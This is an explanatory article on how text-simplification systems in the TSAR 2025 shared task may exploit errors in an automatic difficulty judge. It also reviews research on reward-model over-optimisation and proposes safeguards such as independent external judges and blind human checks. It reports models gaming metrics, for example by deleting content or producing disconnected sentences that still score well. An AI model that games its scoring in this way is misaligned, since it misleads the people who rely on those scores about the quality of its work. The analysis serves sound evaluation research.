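Access to the judge did not guarantee a low RMSE. The STARLING team also used it to choose among candidates, and its three submissions had an RMSE between 0.62 and 0.81. SQUREL's third submission had a high RMSE even though the team used one of the judge's three component models to pick among four versions. That submission mostly replaced single words, so it stayed close to the originals. Selection cannot help much if no candidate is near the target level.

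Shimada and colleagues' revision system had GPT-5 simplify each text, ran the judge on the result, and told GPT-5 when it was too complex or too simple. By the judge's labels, 64.5% of the texts were on target at the first attempt, about the same share as for the teachers. Another 27% reached the target after one to four revisions, and 8.5% never did. Among the texts that GPT-5 revised, average similarity to the original fell from 0.85 to 0.79. The judge's feedback covered only difficulty, so it did not penalise a loss of content.

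The same team found that the judge's labels depended partly on line breaks. When the researchers removed the line breaks from the texts they had selected, without changing the wording, the RMSE rose from 0.12 to 0.26 for one system (from about 3 misses to 13) and from 0.07 to 0.19 for the other (from 1 miss to 7). Nearly all of these texts had started on target, so almost any change in their labels would have made the score worse. The result therefore doesn't prove that line breaks had helped the texts to pass.

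Roșcan and Nisioi (2025), in *Archaeology at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, gave their models up to five attempts per text with similar feedback. In their own tests, this lowered Llama 3.1 8B's RMSE from 0.561 to 0.255, while similarity to the original fell only from 0.794 to 0.781. They also had this model simplify 12,000 texts to both A2 and B1 using the judge's feedback, and trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the results. The small model revised its own texts under the same feedback. Its official RMSE of 0.212 was lower than the larger model's, but its similarity to the original was the second lowest of all 48 submissions.

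This suggests a trade-off between level and meaning, because deleting content may be the easiest way to make text simpler. Before its training, the small model sometimes reduced a paragraph to one or two sentences. But the larger model lost little meaning under the same feedback, so part of the problem was probably the small model's limited ability. The winning system combined a perfect RMSE with high similarity because it had many candidates and selected for both. Roșcan and Nisioi acknowledge that they concentrated on RMSE.

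They also tested Kimi K2, which they did not submit, and suspected that its texts scored well because of weaknesses in the measures. Its RMSE was only 0.173, but when they read the texts, they found many short, disconnected and repetitive sentences. They preferred the texts by Llama 3.1 8B, despite their higher RMSE.

In *SQUREL at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, Sokova, Bezobrazova and Orăsan (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model for the third approach. The model wrote three or four candidates for each text, and training made those with higher rewards more likely. In the first version, a candidate earned 1 point if the judge placed it at the target level, 0.5 if one level off, and nothing if further away. A second reward measured how well the candidate kept the text's meaning.

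The two trained models had RMSEs of 0.63 and 0.72, much worse than the best selection systems and close to the 0.71 of a system that always writes at A2. Sokova and colleagues suggest that the reward partly caused this, because they designed it around adjacent accuracy. The training targets were A1, A2 and B1 in equal numbers, so a model that always wrote at A2 would have earned two thirds of the available points for level. Training was also short, at one or two passes through 1,350 source texts, and a longer run might have given a much better score. Without a score for the untrained model, it is unclear how much the reward helped.

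The reward for meaning did not prevent serious errors. One source text explained that spiders use their venom to stun or kill prey, not mainly to attack people. Three of the trained models' four simplified versions left out the part about people.

### Over-optimised reward models

Chatbot developers face the same problem on a larger scale because they train models on scores from reward models. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in 2022. Collecting human ratings throughout the experiment would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then tuned a language model to the smaller reward models by picking the best of *n* responses or by reinforcement learning.

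At first, tuning raised the responses' scores from both the small reward model and the large one. With more tuning, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's levelled off and then often fell, a pattern called *over-optimisation*.

The researchers measured the amount of tuning by the *KL divergence*, which describes how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original one. When a developer picks the best of *n* responses, it is

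ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

This gives 2.9 for 48 candidates and 5.2 for 480, so ten times as many candidates do not even double the amount of tuning. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the large model's score was approximately

best of *n*: *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: *d* × (*α* − *β* × ln *d*)

Here *α* describes how quickly the responses improve at first, and *β* how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-*n* gain peaks at *d* = *α* ÷ 2*β* and falls back to zero at twice that distance. With larger reward models and more training labels, responses could be tuned further before they got worse. Because the "true" score came from another model, the experiment shows how two judges' scores diverge, and the exact curves may be different for human ratings.

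Later researchers tried to prevent this by combining reward models. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues gave each response the lowest score from several models, or subtracted a penalty when the models disagreed. Both methods greatly reduced over-optimisation. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, found that such combinations help but don't eliminate the problem, because all the models can make the same mistake. Combinations of separately pretrained models worked better than combinations of models that differed only in their fine-tuning. The TSAR judge is closer to the weaker design, since its three models all started from ModernBERT and shared some of their training texts.

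Over-optimisation can also happen without a separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that quality can rise and then fall when developers train a language model directly on human preferences.

### When the improvement is real

Selecting texts with a judge is a sensible way to produce better ones, so a very high score from that same judge is not proof of gaming. In the worked example, selection raised the true success rate from 20% to 43%, and a judge with a specificity of 0.95 would have raised it to 82%.

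The competition offers some evidence that selection can also improve scores it doesn't use. UoL-UPF could not see the teachers' versions of the test texts, so it could not select for similarity to them. After filtering by level, it ranked the candidates by similarity to the original, removed near-duplicates, and submitted the one with the highest average similarity to the others. These steps raised the similarity to the teacher's version from 0.779 to 0.840 for A2 texts and from 0.822 to 0.874 for B1. However, MeaningBERT calculated the similarities for both the selection and the final score, so part of the gain may reflect its errors.

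The team also had a linguist comment on candidates for one text about a crime writer. The linguist considered the submitted version a strong fit for A2 learners, but the judge had also accepted candidates with words the linguist found too hard for A2, such as "knowledge" and "seminars". In one accepted candidate, the writer appeared on "quiet TV programs", whereas in the original the writer was no longer so quiet.

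### Safeguards

One safeguard is a second judge that had no part in producing the texts. Researchers who steer a language model with a classifier often report two accuracy figures, one from the *internal* classifier that guided the model and one from an *external* classifier trained on different data.

Suppose that an external judge has the same sensitivity and specificity as the internal one but makes its errors independently. In the example with 20% good candidates, the two judges would report:

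| | Before selection | After selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 43% | 23 points |
| Internal judge | 42% | 100% | 58 points |
| External judge | 42% | 56% | 14 points |

Correcting the external judge's 56% for its known error rates gives the true 43%. If the external judge shared many of the internal judge's errors and accepted 70% of the bad texts that the internal judge had accepted, it would report 79%, and the correction would give 81% rather than 43%. Different training data make shared errors less likely but do not rule them out, as the work on combined reward models showed.

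An external judge may also place the boundaries between CEFR levels differently. The evaluator should therefore run it on unselected texts as well and measure how much selection raises its rate. If selection raises the internal judge's rate far more than the external judge's, the system has probably exploited the internal judge's errors. The TSAR organisers did not report scores from a second CEFR judge, but researchers could still run one on the submitted texts.

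Organisers can also keep the judge secret until the systems are final. Teams then can't select on its exact errors, but they can still select with a similar judge. In the TSAR competition, the teachers' versions were hidden, but UoL-UPF set out to maximise similarity to them, and its two official submissions had the highest scores of all 48 on that measure. Hiding the teachers' versions also did not correct the measure's own errors. For the text about the crime writer, the candidate that the linguist liked best had a similarity of 0.768 to the teacher's version, while one with invented details had 0.874.

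A secret judge also loses its value if teams can submit repeatedly and see their scores, because they can then pick whichever submissions score best. The TSAR limit of three submissions per team would have allowed little of this. Nobody has rerun the competition with a secret judge, so it is unclear how much the ranking would change.

The most direct safeguard is to have people check the selected texts rather than a sample of unselected candidates, because the judge's mistakes are more common among the texts it has accepted. Three TSAR teams read some of their own texts and found problems that the automatic scores had missed, which is good evidence that such checks are useful. But they read few texts and knew which system had written them, so their findings are not a reliable estimate of how common the problems were.

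A fairly small sample can expose a large gap. If 57% of the selected texts are wrong, the chance that ten random ones are all right is about 1 in 5,000. If 30 out of 30 were right, that would suggest an error rate below about 10%. Checking 30 paragraphs from each of the three perfect TSAR submissions would mean reading 90, which is manageable. Because teachers often disagree by one level, the sample should also include teachers' simplifications and unselected candidates, with nothing to show which is which.
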